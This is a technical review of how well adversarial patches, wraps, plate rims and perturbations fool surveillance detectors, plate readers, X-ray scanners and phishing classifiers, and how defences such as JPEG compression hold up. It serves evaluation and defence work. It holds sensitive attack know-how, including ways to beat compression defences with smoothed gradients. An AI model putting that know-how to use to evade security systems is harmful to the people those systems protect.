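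The camera then processes the image. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) photographed the same scenes with six cameras. One participant carried a patch and another stood nearby without one. The researchers designed their own patch to account for camera processing, which they simulated with a neural network that has six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise reduction. They alternated between changing the patch to hide the person from the detector and changing the simulated camera settings to make the person detectable again, so the final patch had to work under unfavourable settings.

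| Camera | Thys-type patch | New patch, no camera simulation | New patch, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 20% | 55% | 95% |
| Canon | 35% | 70% | 95% |
| iPhone | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Redmi | 10% | 75% | 90% |
| Huawei | 20% | 85% | 100% |
| Samsung | 20% | 75% | 95% |

These are attack success rates against a version of YOLOv5 that the attackers knew. A random-noise patch scored 0% on every camera. The Thys-type patch worked a third of the time with the Canon, but a tester using an iPhone would have dismissed it. Simulating the camera raised the new patch's average success rate from 70% to 96%. Even without the simulation, the new patch did far better than the Thys-type patch, so the simulation accounts for only part of the difference between the two.

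Each figure comes from 20 photographs, so a single photograph changes it by five percentage points. The cameras were two consumer models and four phones, with no surveillance cameras. The simulation left out exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity. Still, the variation is large enough that a tester should photograph patches with the product's own camera.

### Pasting patches into photographs

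The quickest test is to paste a digital patch into existing photographs, which lets a tester try thousands of images in an afternoon. The results can be a poor guide to how well a printed patch works in the real world. In Wei and colleagues' digital test, T-SEA, a patch from 2023, hid 44.5% of people. When printed, it scored 0% on five of the six cameras and 5% on the other.

The weakness of mAP, called average precision (AP) when there is only one class, also matters for patches. In digital tests, T-SEA's patch cut the detector's AP to 21.2%, compared with 37.7% for Wei and colleagues' patch. But T-SEA's patch hid fewer people, and much of its drop in AP came from extra boxes the detector drew.

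Digital scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. Three groups tested the Thys-type patch on versions of YOLOv5 with INRIA photographs. The detector's score under attack was 13.4% in one test, 67.7% in another, and between 33% and 81% in the third, depending on the detector's size. The groups used different patch sizes and detector versions, and they didn't all build the patch on the same detector.

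In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) tested the same patches both ways. They made 60 patches designed to cause false detections of objects such as apples and suitcases, and printed them 10 inches (25 cm) wide. Twenty volunteers then took 1,011 photographs of them in public places. The table shows how often a patch made the detector it was built for detect the intended object. "Small" means the patch filled less than 10% of the picture.

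| Detector | Pasted, all sizes | Photographed, all sizes | Pasted, small | Photographed, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

The attack lost most of its effect when the patches were printed and photographed, but much of that loss probably came from their smaller size in the picture. The pasted patches filled 5–25% of the picture and the photographed ones typically about 2%, and small patches rarely worked in either test. When Braunegg and colleagues counted any false detection, a clear gap remained even for small patches. On Faster R-CNN, for example, the rate was 80% for pasted patches and 41% for photographed ones.

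### Rendering patches realistically

A patch pasted onto a photograph is usually too bright and faces the viewer squarely. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, tried to fix both problems for 14,651 road signs in street photographs. They estimated each sign's perspective from its corners and its lighting from its darkest and brightest areas. The lighting step replaces each pixel value p in the patch with c · p + d. On a shaded sign with c = 0.5 and d = 0.1, white drops from 1.0 to 0.6 and black rises from 0 to 0.1, which halves the patch's contrast.

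To check how realistic the rendered patches were, the researchers compared them with real patches, photographing 44 pairs of signs with and without one. They then measured how often patches made a detector miss or mislabel a sign. For comparison, they ran a test that placed a clean drawing of each sign on random backgrounds, as much earlier work did.

| Detector | 10-inch patch, drawn sign | 10-inch patch, real sign | Large patches, drawn sign | Large patches, real sign |
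|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The simple test overstated attack success in every case, by up to 61 percentage points. It also produced a different ranking of the signs, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct its results. Lighting mattered more than perspective. Removing the lighting step raised attack success by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

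Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. That is fair for the 10-inch patch, but not for two patches of 10 by 20 inches, which beat all three ordinary detectors on more than 80% of real signs. The team argues that such large patches would attract attention, but that may not matter to an intruder in an unattended yard at night.

The benchmark doesn't account for printing, and its signs are flat and rigid, unlike people. Its main results compare patched signs with bare ones, but a large patch hides much of a sign, so a plain sheet of the same size might cause some of the same failures.

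### Showing patches on a screen

Trials with people are hard to repeat because people don't stand in exactly the same way each time. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* replaced the person with a life-size cardboard cut-out and the printed patch with a flat screen, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. Patches could then be swapped without moving anything. The study filmed six cut-outs from 2 to 9 m away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees above or below. For each patch, it took the detector's highest score in each frame and averaged those scores. It repeated the measurements with a black screen and with random noise.

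The superpixel patches beat the Thys-type patch at most distances and angles. All the patches tended to weaken with distance, but the detector's scores also fell for cut-outs with no patch. A tester who measured only patched cut-outs at 9 m could therefore mistake the detector's ordinary failure at long range for a successful attack. The curves also had large, unexplained spikes, so a measurement at a single distance is unreliable.

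Patches built on YOLOv2 also fooled some other detectors in digital tests, but the researchers say their physical transfer results were "not good enough to be reported". Those results would have been useful because most real attackers don't have the product's model. In tests with real people, the patches failed in most cases where the wearer moved sideways or turned.

Displaying a patch on a screen doesn't reproduce the effects of ink and folds, and a screen gives off its own light instead of reflecting the light in the scene. Screen tests are good for comparing patches or software versions under the same conditions, but they can't show how often a printed patch would work outdoors.

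### Printed trials

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) had volunteers wear printed patches 24 cm square. They tested three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 m) and three angles (straight on and 30 degrees to either side), with 20 trials for each of the nine combinations. The patch worked better at 1 and 1.5 m than at 0.5 m, and best when the wearer faced the camera. The researchers describe success at 30 degrees as acceptable.

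The protocol is clear and other testers can copy it, but the distances are very short for surveillance. A camera mounted 3 m up is at least 1.7 m from a patch worn 1.3 m above the ground, which is farther than the longest distance in the trial. The paper compares patched people with unpatched ones and describes no trial with a plain or random patch of the same size.

Patches look less effective when tested over a wider range of conditions. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed 30 kinds of patch at 3, 6 and 9 m, at angles of up to 90 degrees to either side and under five light levels. The attack weakened with distance, with the detector's AP for people rising from about 60% to 85%. It was also weaker in brighter light. All 540 frames came from one phone, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that another camera might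 give different figures.

### Controls

A person holding a large board is harder to recognise whatever is printed on it. To separate the pattern from the board, a trial needs the same person in the same positions with

- no patch, to show how often the product misses people anyway;
- a plain patch of equal size, to show the effect of covering part of the body;
- a random patch of equal size, to show the effect of a busy texture.

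The digital results in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* show how much this matters. AP without a patch is defined as 100%, as in Thys and colleagues' test. The last column gives the AP loss from the random patch divided by the AP loss from the Thys-type patch.

| Detector | AP, random patch | AP, Thys-type patch | Share of the loss that a random patch also caused |
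|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (patch built on it) | 92.2% | 25.0% | 10% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5% | 72.6% | 20% |
| DETR | 77.7% | 51.2% | 46% |
| YOLOv5x | 88.4% | 80.7% | 60% |

On YOLOv2, the patch's pattern causes nearly all of the drop in average precision. On YOLOv5x, the patch cut average precision by 19 points, but noise cut it by almost 12, so reporting only the 19-point drop would be accurate but quite misleading.

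Tests also need more than one adversarial patch. In the same experiments, a patch made without the printability term left YOLOv2 with an AP of 44.6%, compared with 25.0% for the one made with it. The term restricts the patch's colours, which shouldn't make a purely digital attack stronger, so the difference may be luck in the optimisation. Making several patches from different random starts would show how much the results vary by chance.

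Attacks that create false detections need a further control, a non-adversarial image. Brown and colleagues tested a picture of a real toaster, which fooled classifiers much less often than their patch did. Braunegg and colleagues found that detectors often mistook their round patches for doughnuts or frisbees and their square ones for kites. Detectors might make the same mistakes with a plain coloured disc, so some of the untargeted successes may have little to do with the adversarial pattern.

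A trial that combines a patch with bad conditions also needs to test those conditions without the patch. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) reports that a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 29.8% with patches, and to 3.4% with patches and image noise. Its accuracy table has no column for noise without patches, so it doesn't show how much of the second fall the noise would have caused by itself.

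### Do patch defences work?

Most patch defences find the suspicious area and blank it out or repair it before the detector runs. Zheng and colleagues tested nine of these, plus two with mathematical guarantees, on 94 patches and 11 detectors. The table shows six of them, with the average precision (AP) for detecting people under attacks that try to hide them. The last column gives the worst result across all detectors and attacks.

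| Defence | How it finds the patch | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – |
| SAC | A network trained to outline patches | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| NAPGuard | A detector trained on patches | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| PAD | Areas that don't fit the rest of the scene | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NutNet | Areas unlike ordinary images | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| LGS | Areas with abrupt changes in texture | 71.6% | 29.6% |
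| DIFFender | An image-generating model | 56.2% | 12.0% |

PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. It also did worse in the printed trial than expected from its digital score, because it sometimes misidentified people as patches and removed them. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet was better at restoring detections. A vendor's figure for "patches found" is therefore a poor substitute for the share of people detected.

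All the figures in the table come from patches built to fool the detector without accounting for the defence. Zheng and colleagues then tried adaptive attacks, which easily bypassed SAC and weakened NAPGuard. LGS looks for abrupt changes, so they made their patches smoother. PAD resisted the attacks well, and DIFFender was weakened less than NutNet.

Zheng and colleagues attribute those two successes to PAD's large model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain, and DIFFender's randomness, which makes the attack hard to optimise. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and averaged gradients to break several defences with these properties, so PAD and DIFFender may only appear robust because the attacks on them were too weak. The result for Jedi, which looks for unusually complex areas, is easier to believe, because a patch simple enough to escape it also loses much of its effect on the detector.

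Newer defences need the same scrutiny. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence light enough to run on a camera's own processor and reports that it recovers up to 77% of a model's accuracy. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the defence, but its experimental set-up lists three standard published attacks. A buyer should ask for results against patches designed to beat PatchBlock.

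Defences that learn from examples can also fail on new styles of patch. With SAC, AP was only 4.2% against one design missing from its training data. AP rose to 71.3% after Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection, which also lacked that design. Braunegg and colleagues trained one patch-finder on adversarial patches and another on squares and circles of random noise. Both found the printed patches about equally well, so they may have learned only to spot bright, busy shapes. If so, a poster or a patterned shirt could cause false alarms, and a tester should include some of each.

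Adversarial training on patched images has produced the most encouraging results. In Wei and colleagues' printed test, it cut the success rate of their best patch from 95.8% to 0%. In digital tests, however, the trained detector scored 96.3% on people with the patch and only 84.6% on people without it, probably because it had learned to associate this kind of patch with people. Hingun and colleagues saw a similar effect with DINO, which missed 9.4% of bare signs after training but only 1.8% of signs with a small patch. They also built new patches against their trained detectors, and even patches tailored to each sign succeeded only 2.7% of the time against DINO. This surprised them so much that they called for further research before anyone relies on the result.

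Certified defences come with a proof that patches within stated limits on size and number cannot change certain results. Against a single T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, the certified defence ObjectSeeker reached an AP of 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet. NutNet's higher score is for one known attack, while ObjectSeeker's proof also covers patches not yet invented, provided they stay within the stated limits.

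## What do evasion results show about deployed products?

A security product fails when it doesn't do the job its buyer paid for, such as raising an alarm, logging a number plate or stopping a knife at a checkpoint. Fooling a model can cause such a failure but often doesn't, because the product may use a different model or have other ways to catch what its model missed. Both problems came up in August 2026, when a car covered in an adversarial pattern drove past a plate-reading camera in Las Vegas and made international news.

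### What noRecognition measured

The pattern came from noRecognition, a project by security professional Bill Swearingen, who uses AI to design prints for clothes and car wraps meant to hide people and cars from detection software. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, an Italian news report, relays the main figures from the project's results page. The project ran 31.7 million trials on eleven models. All the trials were digital, with simulated printing and filming, and the project had full access to the models' weights. Against a detector extracted from a real camera, the best pattern caused 148 misses in 240 trials, or 61.7%. The project also reports 90% on YOLOv5, but it reports no single pattern that beats all eleven models.

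The 31.7 million figure measures how long the search ran, not how well the patterns work. The 61.7% comes from 240 trials, so its margin of error is about six points either way. A large search is also likely to select a pattern that scored well partly by luck. If 1,000 patterns all had a true miss rate of 55% and the project tested each one 240 times, the best would score about 65% by chance. Retesting the selected pattern on fresh trials would remove this bias.

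hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a radio hobbyist's account of the project under its other name, lists the eleven models. Five detect people, four detect faces and two recognise faces. None is listed as a vehicle detector or a plate reader. The 148 misses came from simulated people in full-coverage garments, so they can't tell a buyer how often a wrapped car would get past a camera.

Assodigitale instead lists Flock plate readers, Axon body cameras and cameras that use Clearview AI among the targets. Both accounts could be right if the project chose public models that it believes resemble those products. In that case, most of the eleven are surrogates, and a pattern that evades a surrogate may fail against the product itself.

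The project uses a good control. According to hamradio.my, it compares each pattern with a solid black garment of the same size and subtracts the black garment's score. But the site doesn't give the black garment's score alongside the 148 misses. If, for example, the detector also missed 24 of the 240 people in plain black, the pattern would account for 124 misses, or 51.7%.

Adversarial clothing also has to work on different bodies. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) reviewed physical attacks that used hats, clothing and glasses. It found that clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height or weight, or how they wore the clothes, according to its researchers, quoted in VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020). hamradio.my reports that noRecognition scores its patterns on simulated people the optimiser hasn't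 seen. This is better than reusing the people it optimised on, but it is still a simulation.

### One drive past a Flock camera

Flock Safety sells cameras that read number plates and log passing vehicles, mostly to American police forces and communities. On 7 August, during the Def Con hacker conference, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media drove a wrapped 2009 Toyota Yaris past one. According to the project, the camera raised no alert. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, as TechSpot reported. The headline of Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) made the stronger claim that Flock's cameras "couldn't tell it was a car". Centrum.cz's Czech report, *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, noted that the public evidence was one test on one camera, with no independent audit, raw logs or full video.

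Donut Media's video was less flattering. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. It still detected the car with the bodywork wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also covered the windows.

Covering the windows may have been enough to hide the car, regardless of what was printed on the film. Carscoops mentions no control run in which the same car, including its windows, was covered in plain white film.

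It also doesn't say how many times the car drove past. If a camera misses one ordinary car in ten, a car without the pattern has a 10% chance of being missed on a single pass and, if the passes are independent, a 0.1% chance of being missed three times in a row. Real miss rates may be high. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* says that Roseville, California, reported correct plate readings from its Flock cameras only 29% of the time. That figure is second-hand, and reading a plate is harder than detecting a car, but it is a good reason to make a few dozen passes with the unwrapped car first.

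The body wrap's failure is also puzzling because its task looks easier than the one in the digital tests. Swearingen says the camera saves a photo only when it detects a vehicle with at least 75% confidence. If he is right, the wrap had to lower that confidence by a little over 15 points. The digital tests used a threshold of 0.25, and in an example on the project's website a person in an ordinary T-shirt scored 0.89, so the pattern had to lower the score by 64 points. This comparison is rough because scores from different models aren't on a common scale. Printed patches have often done much worse than their digital versions.

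The reports also disagree about whether the system keeps footage of a car it misses. Carscoops writes that the camera doesn't save a photo below the threshold, while Assodigitale writes that the system kept the video. An officer who knows the time and place can still find the car only if the system kept the video. Centrum.cz adds that a car without a detection box never enters the searchable database, so nobody could trace its route. The alert logs and stored footage would show which account is correct, but the project hasn't published the logs.

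### What the coverage claimed

Swearingen was fairly careful about the digital results. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he calls beating a single model "a solved problem" and says he is still looking for one pattern that works across many. Some of the coverage did not distinguish between the two.

| Claim | Evidence |
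|---|---|
| Flock's cameras "couldn't tell it was a car" (Carscoops, August) | One camera detected the car with its body wrapped, and failed to trigger once the windows were covered too |
| Patterns "good enough to scramble 11 computer vision models" (Fast Company Middle East) | Swearingen says he has beaten every model he tested, but no one pattern beats all eleven |
| Patterns that "scramble Flock cameras' detection software" (Jalopnik) | The digital tests used models for people and faces, and the physical evidence is the Yaris test |

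Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, did warn of "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

Swearingen also has a commercial interest, since his clothing campaign had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. He keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them. That makes sense for someone selling camouflage, but it prevents outsiders from checking his best results.

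### A rim around a number plate

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, documented their test much better. They printed a patterned poster, mounted it behind a car's number plate to form a border, and photographed the car from a grid of positions up to 50 feet (15 m) away. They attacked fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader whose weights they had. It uses one model to find the plate and another to read the characters.

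They made one rim to prevent correct readings and another to make the reader output a chosen plate number.

| | Disruption rim | Impersonation rim |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in correct readings, digital test | 72.5% | 56.7% |
| Fall in correct readings, physical tests | 49.2% | 39.8% |
| Chosen plate number returned, physical tests | – | 13.8% |

These falls are relative to the reader's performance without a rim. Even then, it often failed to find the plate at long range, so the researchers switched to a larger detection model for part of the test. If the reader normally gets 60% of images right, a fall of 49.2% would leave it with 30.5%. If the product takes ten images as the car goes by, and the errors are independent, the chance that none of the ten readings is correct is only 2.6%. But neighbouring frames tend to produce the same errors, and the product still has to pick the correct reading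 out of the ten.

The disruption rim cut correct readings by 60% in full sunlight but raised them by 35% at night with a camera flash. Kalidasu and Ganapathy attribute the increase to both the rim and the flash. They had designed the rim to attract a detection box large enough to cover it, which helped the reader find the plate, and the flash made the plate's reflective surface so bright that the characters were easy to read. Many commercial plate readers light the plate with an infrared flash, so the night result may be the most relevant one. The researchers leave infrared cameras to future work.

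The impersonation rim poses a different risk, because a false reading can put an innocent driver under suspicion. But its 13.8% success rate comes from an easy case, in which the chosen number differed from the real one by only two characters.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy deliberately didn't test the rim on commercial systems, and they don't claim that it would work on another car or plate. Even if it did, a misread plate might not hide the car, because some systems can identify a car without its plate (Schneier on Security, *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, 2026). Centrum.cz lists make, model, colour, damage and modifications among the details such systems collect. Few other cars have a strange poster around the number plate, so the rim itself could help identify the car.

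### Tracking over many frames

Dela Cruz and colleagues propose testing attacks on surveillance in five successive stages: digital tests on one model, printed patterns at short range, changes of distance and camera, tracking over time, and visible and thermal sensors together. They find that most papers cover only the early stages. noRecognition's 148 misses belong to the first stage. The plate rim reached the third stage, but each set of viewing angles used only one camera.

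A typical tracker predicts where a person will be in the next frame and checks for a detection nearby. If there is none, it keeps the track open for a while in case the person reappears. For example, if a tracker drops the track after 30 frames without a detection, and frames are independent, an attack that hides the person in 90% of frames has a 4% chance of hiding them for any given run of 30. If the attack hides them in 98% of frames, the chance is 55%.

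*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for trackers in self-driving cars. Attacks that targeted only the detector needed a success rate above 98% to affect tracking, and no existing attack achieved that. The paper's own attack replaces an object's box with one that is slightly shifted. The tracker then predicts that the object is moving in the direction of the shift and searches for it in the wrong area. Attacking an average of three frames was enough for a success rate of nearly 100%, compared with at most 25% for attacks aimed only at detection. These were digital attacks on driving footage, so the figures don't carry over directly to a printed shirt and a fixed camera.

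Attackers can also optimise clothing to evade detection across whole video sequences. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports that printed garments designed this way reliably suppressed detection in indoor and outdoor recordings. Treating frames as independent would understate the threat from such clothing.

A product can fail even when its detector never misses. For example, an alarm may be set to go off when the same person stays in a yard for more than two seconds. If an attack makes the tracker give that person a new identity every 1.5 seconds, the timer keeps restarting and the alarm stays silent, even though the detector found the person in every frame. Dela Cruz and colleagues therefore want tests to measure whether the system keeps the right identity over time. For this alarm, the useful measurements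 are the number of identity changes, the longest unbroken track and whether the alarm went off.

### Heat and X-rays

A printed pattern changes how someone looks in visible light but has little effect on the heat they give off. Whether adding a thermal camera helps depends on how the product combines its output with the visible-light camera's. Suppose a patterned jacket hides its wearer from the visible-light camera 70% of the time, and the thermal camera misses 10% of people regardless of clothing.

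- If either sensor can raise the alarm, the product misses the intruder only when both fail: 0.70 × 0.10 = 7%.
- If both sensors must agree, which reduces false alarms, the product misses the intruder when either fails: 1 − 0.30 × 0.90 = 73%.

The second product is slightly worse than the visible camera alone. Both figures assume that the sensors fail independently. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that results from visible light alone can overstate or understate the practical risk. They also suggest treating disagreement between the sensors as a warning sign, which would catch the wearer of a jacket that works only in visible light.

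Some attacks target both visible-light and infrared cameras. The review lists a 2023 patch that works on both, a 2025 version designed to carry over between detectors, and 2026 clothing that the wearer activates with heat. This clothing could pass a test while inactive and still defeat the cameras later. The review gives no success rates for these attacks, so it shows only that they exist.

Baggage scanners are harder to attack with printed patterns because X-rays pass through ink. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) used small metal objects instead. They optimised the objects' shapes with gradients from a surrogate model and used a second algorithm to choose where to place them in a bag. They then made real objects and scanned them with a commercial X-ray machine.

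That is stronger evidence than a digital test because the images came from real scanning equipment. But at a checkpoint, an officer usually looks at the same image and might open a bag because of an odd piece of metal. A success rate against the detector doesn't account for this. A checkpoint test would need to count the bags that get through without a search, and include bags that contain the metal objects and nothing prohibited.

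### When people check the output

Human review helps only if the product passes the case to a person. Suppose a phishing detector blocks pages that score above 0.8, allows pages below 0.2 and sends everything in between to analysts. If an attack lowers a fake login page's score from 0.95 to 0.50, the page goes to an analyst, who will probably recognise it. If the attack lowers the score to 0.10, the detector allows the page without review.

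Cameras have the same weakness, because staff who watch only the clips that come with an alert won't see an intruder the detector missed. They may still find the footage the next day, which helps an investigation but doesn't stop a burglary. If footage of a wrapped car exists, the car would be easy to spot in a later review. Carscoops remarks on how much the Yaris would stand out among other cars.

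A test with human reviewers should therefore record how many attacked inputs reach them and how many they judge correctly. It should also use a realistic workload, since a reviewer with three suspicious pages to examine will do better than one with 300.

### What real attackers do

In the position paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that research has concentrated on the wrong attacks. Attackers want a result at the lowest cost, and simple tricks are usually enough. They think this is why many companies haven't prioritised defences against adversarial examples, and they want threat models to include the cost of an attack.

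The researchers' best evidence for image models comes from a commercial phishing detector, the one in the NIST terminology report that sends uncertain cases to analysts. Among 4,600 web pages the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which anyone can do in a basic photo editor, and none of the 100 pages seemed to involve optimisation. A blurred bank logo can fail to match the detector's stored copy and still convince a hurried customer.

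Opponents of Flock cameras seem to prefer simple methods too. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes people damaging the cameras and pressing their councils to remove them, neither of which requires access to the model's weights. At least 100 cities have switched off cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies, according to DeFlock, a group that tracks the cameras.

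The phishing sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, which is a serious limitation. If an attack had made the detector confident that a page was safe, the researchers would never have examined that page. Their 100 pages are therefore good evidence of what partly successful attackers do, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses anything better.

Newer work on phishing detectors avoids part of this problem by starting from known phishing pages. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on 451,000 real phishing pages. Some models that had been accurate on curated test sets did much worse on these pages. Attackers often got past the detectors with simple changes such as leaving out the logo, which supports Apruzzese and colleagues. But several models also showed weaknesses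 when the researchers altered logos themselves, using both visible changes and subtle perturbations.

Apruzzese also co-wrote a study that did compute gradients. In *Attacking Logo-based Phishing Website Detectors with Adversarial Perturbations*, Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023) trained a network to make small changes to brand logos. The altered logos evaded detection up to 95% of the time, and people in a user study saw no significant difference from the originals. The two positions are compatible because attackers may have little need for optimised logos while blurring works, but could use them if it stopped working.

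### Why test for attacks nobody has used yet

A record of past attacks shows what took little effort and worked against past products. If a vendor retrains its phishing detector to recognise blurred and cropped logos, attackers who relied on them will look for other methods, and a test based only on last year's attacks can't show how the detector will perform against those methods. This is the main argument for also testing what a capable attacker could do, even if no such attacker has been observed.

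Gradient attacks are also getting easier to carry out. Kalidasu and Ganapathy spent less than $100 on their plate rim, about half of it on printing, and had commercial AI assistants write all the code. When Apruzzese and colleagues wrote their paper in 2022, the same attack would have required a fair amount of machine-learning experience.

Most attackers would not have to compute adversarial patterns themselves, because one person can design patterns and sell them to others. noRecognition is doing this with small runs of T-shirts and sweatshirts, each with a pattern generated for one buyer.

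Vendors should still test simple attacks as well as strong ones. If blurring the logo reduces a phishing detector's accuracy from 95% to 60%, criminals can exploit that weakness immediately, and the vendor should fix it before paying for PGD tests.

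## What does compression do to attacks and to ordinary accuracy?

Cameras, phones and web servers compress most images before a security model receives them. Compression makes files smaller by discarding detail that people barely notice. A small adversarial perturbation consists largely of such detail, so compression can remove it. Researchers have therefore proposed JPEG, the most common format for photographs, as a defence that needs little computation. It works well only when attackers don't account for it, and it makes models less accurate on ordinary images.

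### How JPEG discards detail

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, describe JPEG as four steps. The encoder

1. converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels;
2. shrinks the colour channels, because people see colour less sharply than brightness;
3. cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as 64 frequency coefficients;
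4. divides each coefficient by a step and rounds the result to a whole number.

Each coefficient measures how much of one wave pattern a block contains. The first gives the block's average brightness and the last gives its finest detail. In the brightness channel, nearly all the loss comes from the rounding:

stored value = step × round(coefficient / step)

Suppose a coefficient is 52 and the step is 10. The encoder divides to get 5.2 and rounds to 5, so the model receives 50. If an attack adds 2, the coefficient becomes 54, which also rounds to 50, so compression removes the change. If the attack adds 4, the coefficient becomes 56, which rounds to 60, so the model receives a change of 10 instead of 4.

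JPEG removes fine noise much better than it removes broad changes in brightness. Most fine-detail coefficients in ordinary photographs are close to zero, and small changes to those nearly always vanish when JPEG rounds them. If coefficients were instead spread evenly between multiples of 10, a change of 4 would vanish 60% of the time and grow to 10 the other 40%, so the average change would still be 4.

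The quality setting controls the steps. These are the steps for the brightness channel in libjpeg, a widely used JPEG library:

| JPEG quality | Step for average brightness | Step for finest detail |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2 | 10 |
| 75 | 8 | 50 |
| 50 | 16 | 99 |
| 25 | 32 | 198 |

On a grey image, an attack with ε = 8/255 changes each pixel by up to 8. If the attack spreads its changes evenly over JPEG's 64 frequencies, each coefficient moves by about 8. At quality 75, that is a full quantization step for average brightness, but a fine-detail coefficient that starts at zero has to move by 25 to avoid being rounded back to zero. An attacker who puts all of the allowed change into average brightness can move that coefficient by 64, or eight steps.

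### From defence to bypass

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that JPEG compression often reversed much of the accuracy loss from small FGSM changes to an image, but wasn't enough against larger ones.

Das and colleagues tested FGSM and DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs at different compression quality settings. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools the model. As quality fell, attack success first dropped and then rose, probably because heavy compression itself confuses the classifier. DeepFool's success fell sharply even at quality 100, where the rounding is very slight. The researchers suggest that shrinking the colour channels removed the attack's changes. A tester who saves attack images at quality 100 may therefore damage them.

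The same team retrained its classifier on JPEG-compressed images, making nine versions at qualities from 100 down to 20. The version trained at quality 20 was the best of the nine on images of that quality and the worst on images of quality 100. Retraining can recover some of the accuracy lost to compression, but only if the vendor trains at the quality the product uses. In 2018 the team followed this work with SHIELD, which also used JPEG as a filter in front of the classifier.

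*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that JPEG2000 protected better than JPEG against FGSM and iterative FGSM, especially at high compression. It attributes most of both formats' benefit to the removal of fine detail.

These early studies mostly attacked the bare classifier and then compressed the result. An attacker who knows about the JPEG step will want to include it in the attack, but the rounding shatters the gradients that PGD needs. Richard Shin and Dawn Song solved this at a 2017 workshop by using a smooth approximation of JPEG. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) describes two ways to smooth the rounding, one with a polynomial and one with a Fourier series. A common polynomial is

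smooth(c) = round(c) + (c − round(c))³

where c is the coefficient divided by its step. At c = 5.2 the slope is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, and at c = 5.4 it is 0.48. The slope is greatest just before the value jumps to 6, so the attack concentrates on coefficients that a small push will enlarge.

A simpler method is the straight-through estimator, a form of BPDA that ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) presents its use for the whole JPEG process as new in work on adversarial examples, but that seems overstated. With the rounding ignored, multiplying by the quantization step cancels the earlier division, so apart from the shrunken colour channels, the gradient is the same as if JPEG did nothing. Räber and colleagues had already tested that approximation on JPEG in 2025.

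Räber and colleagues describe Shin and Song's attack as bypassing the defence entirely. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) reports only that such images resist compression "to some extent". The attack may work only at the quality setting it was built for. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) says that an image built for quality 50 will fail at quality 75, even though 75 discards less. The earlier example helps to explain why. Going from quality 50 to 75 roughly halves the steps. With a step of 5 instead of 10, the change from 52 to 56 reaches the model as a change from 50 to 55, so the attacker gets a change of 5 instead of the planned 10.

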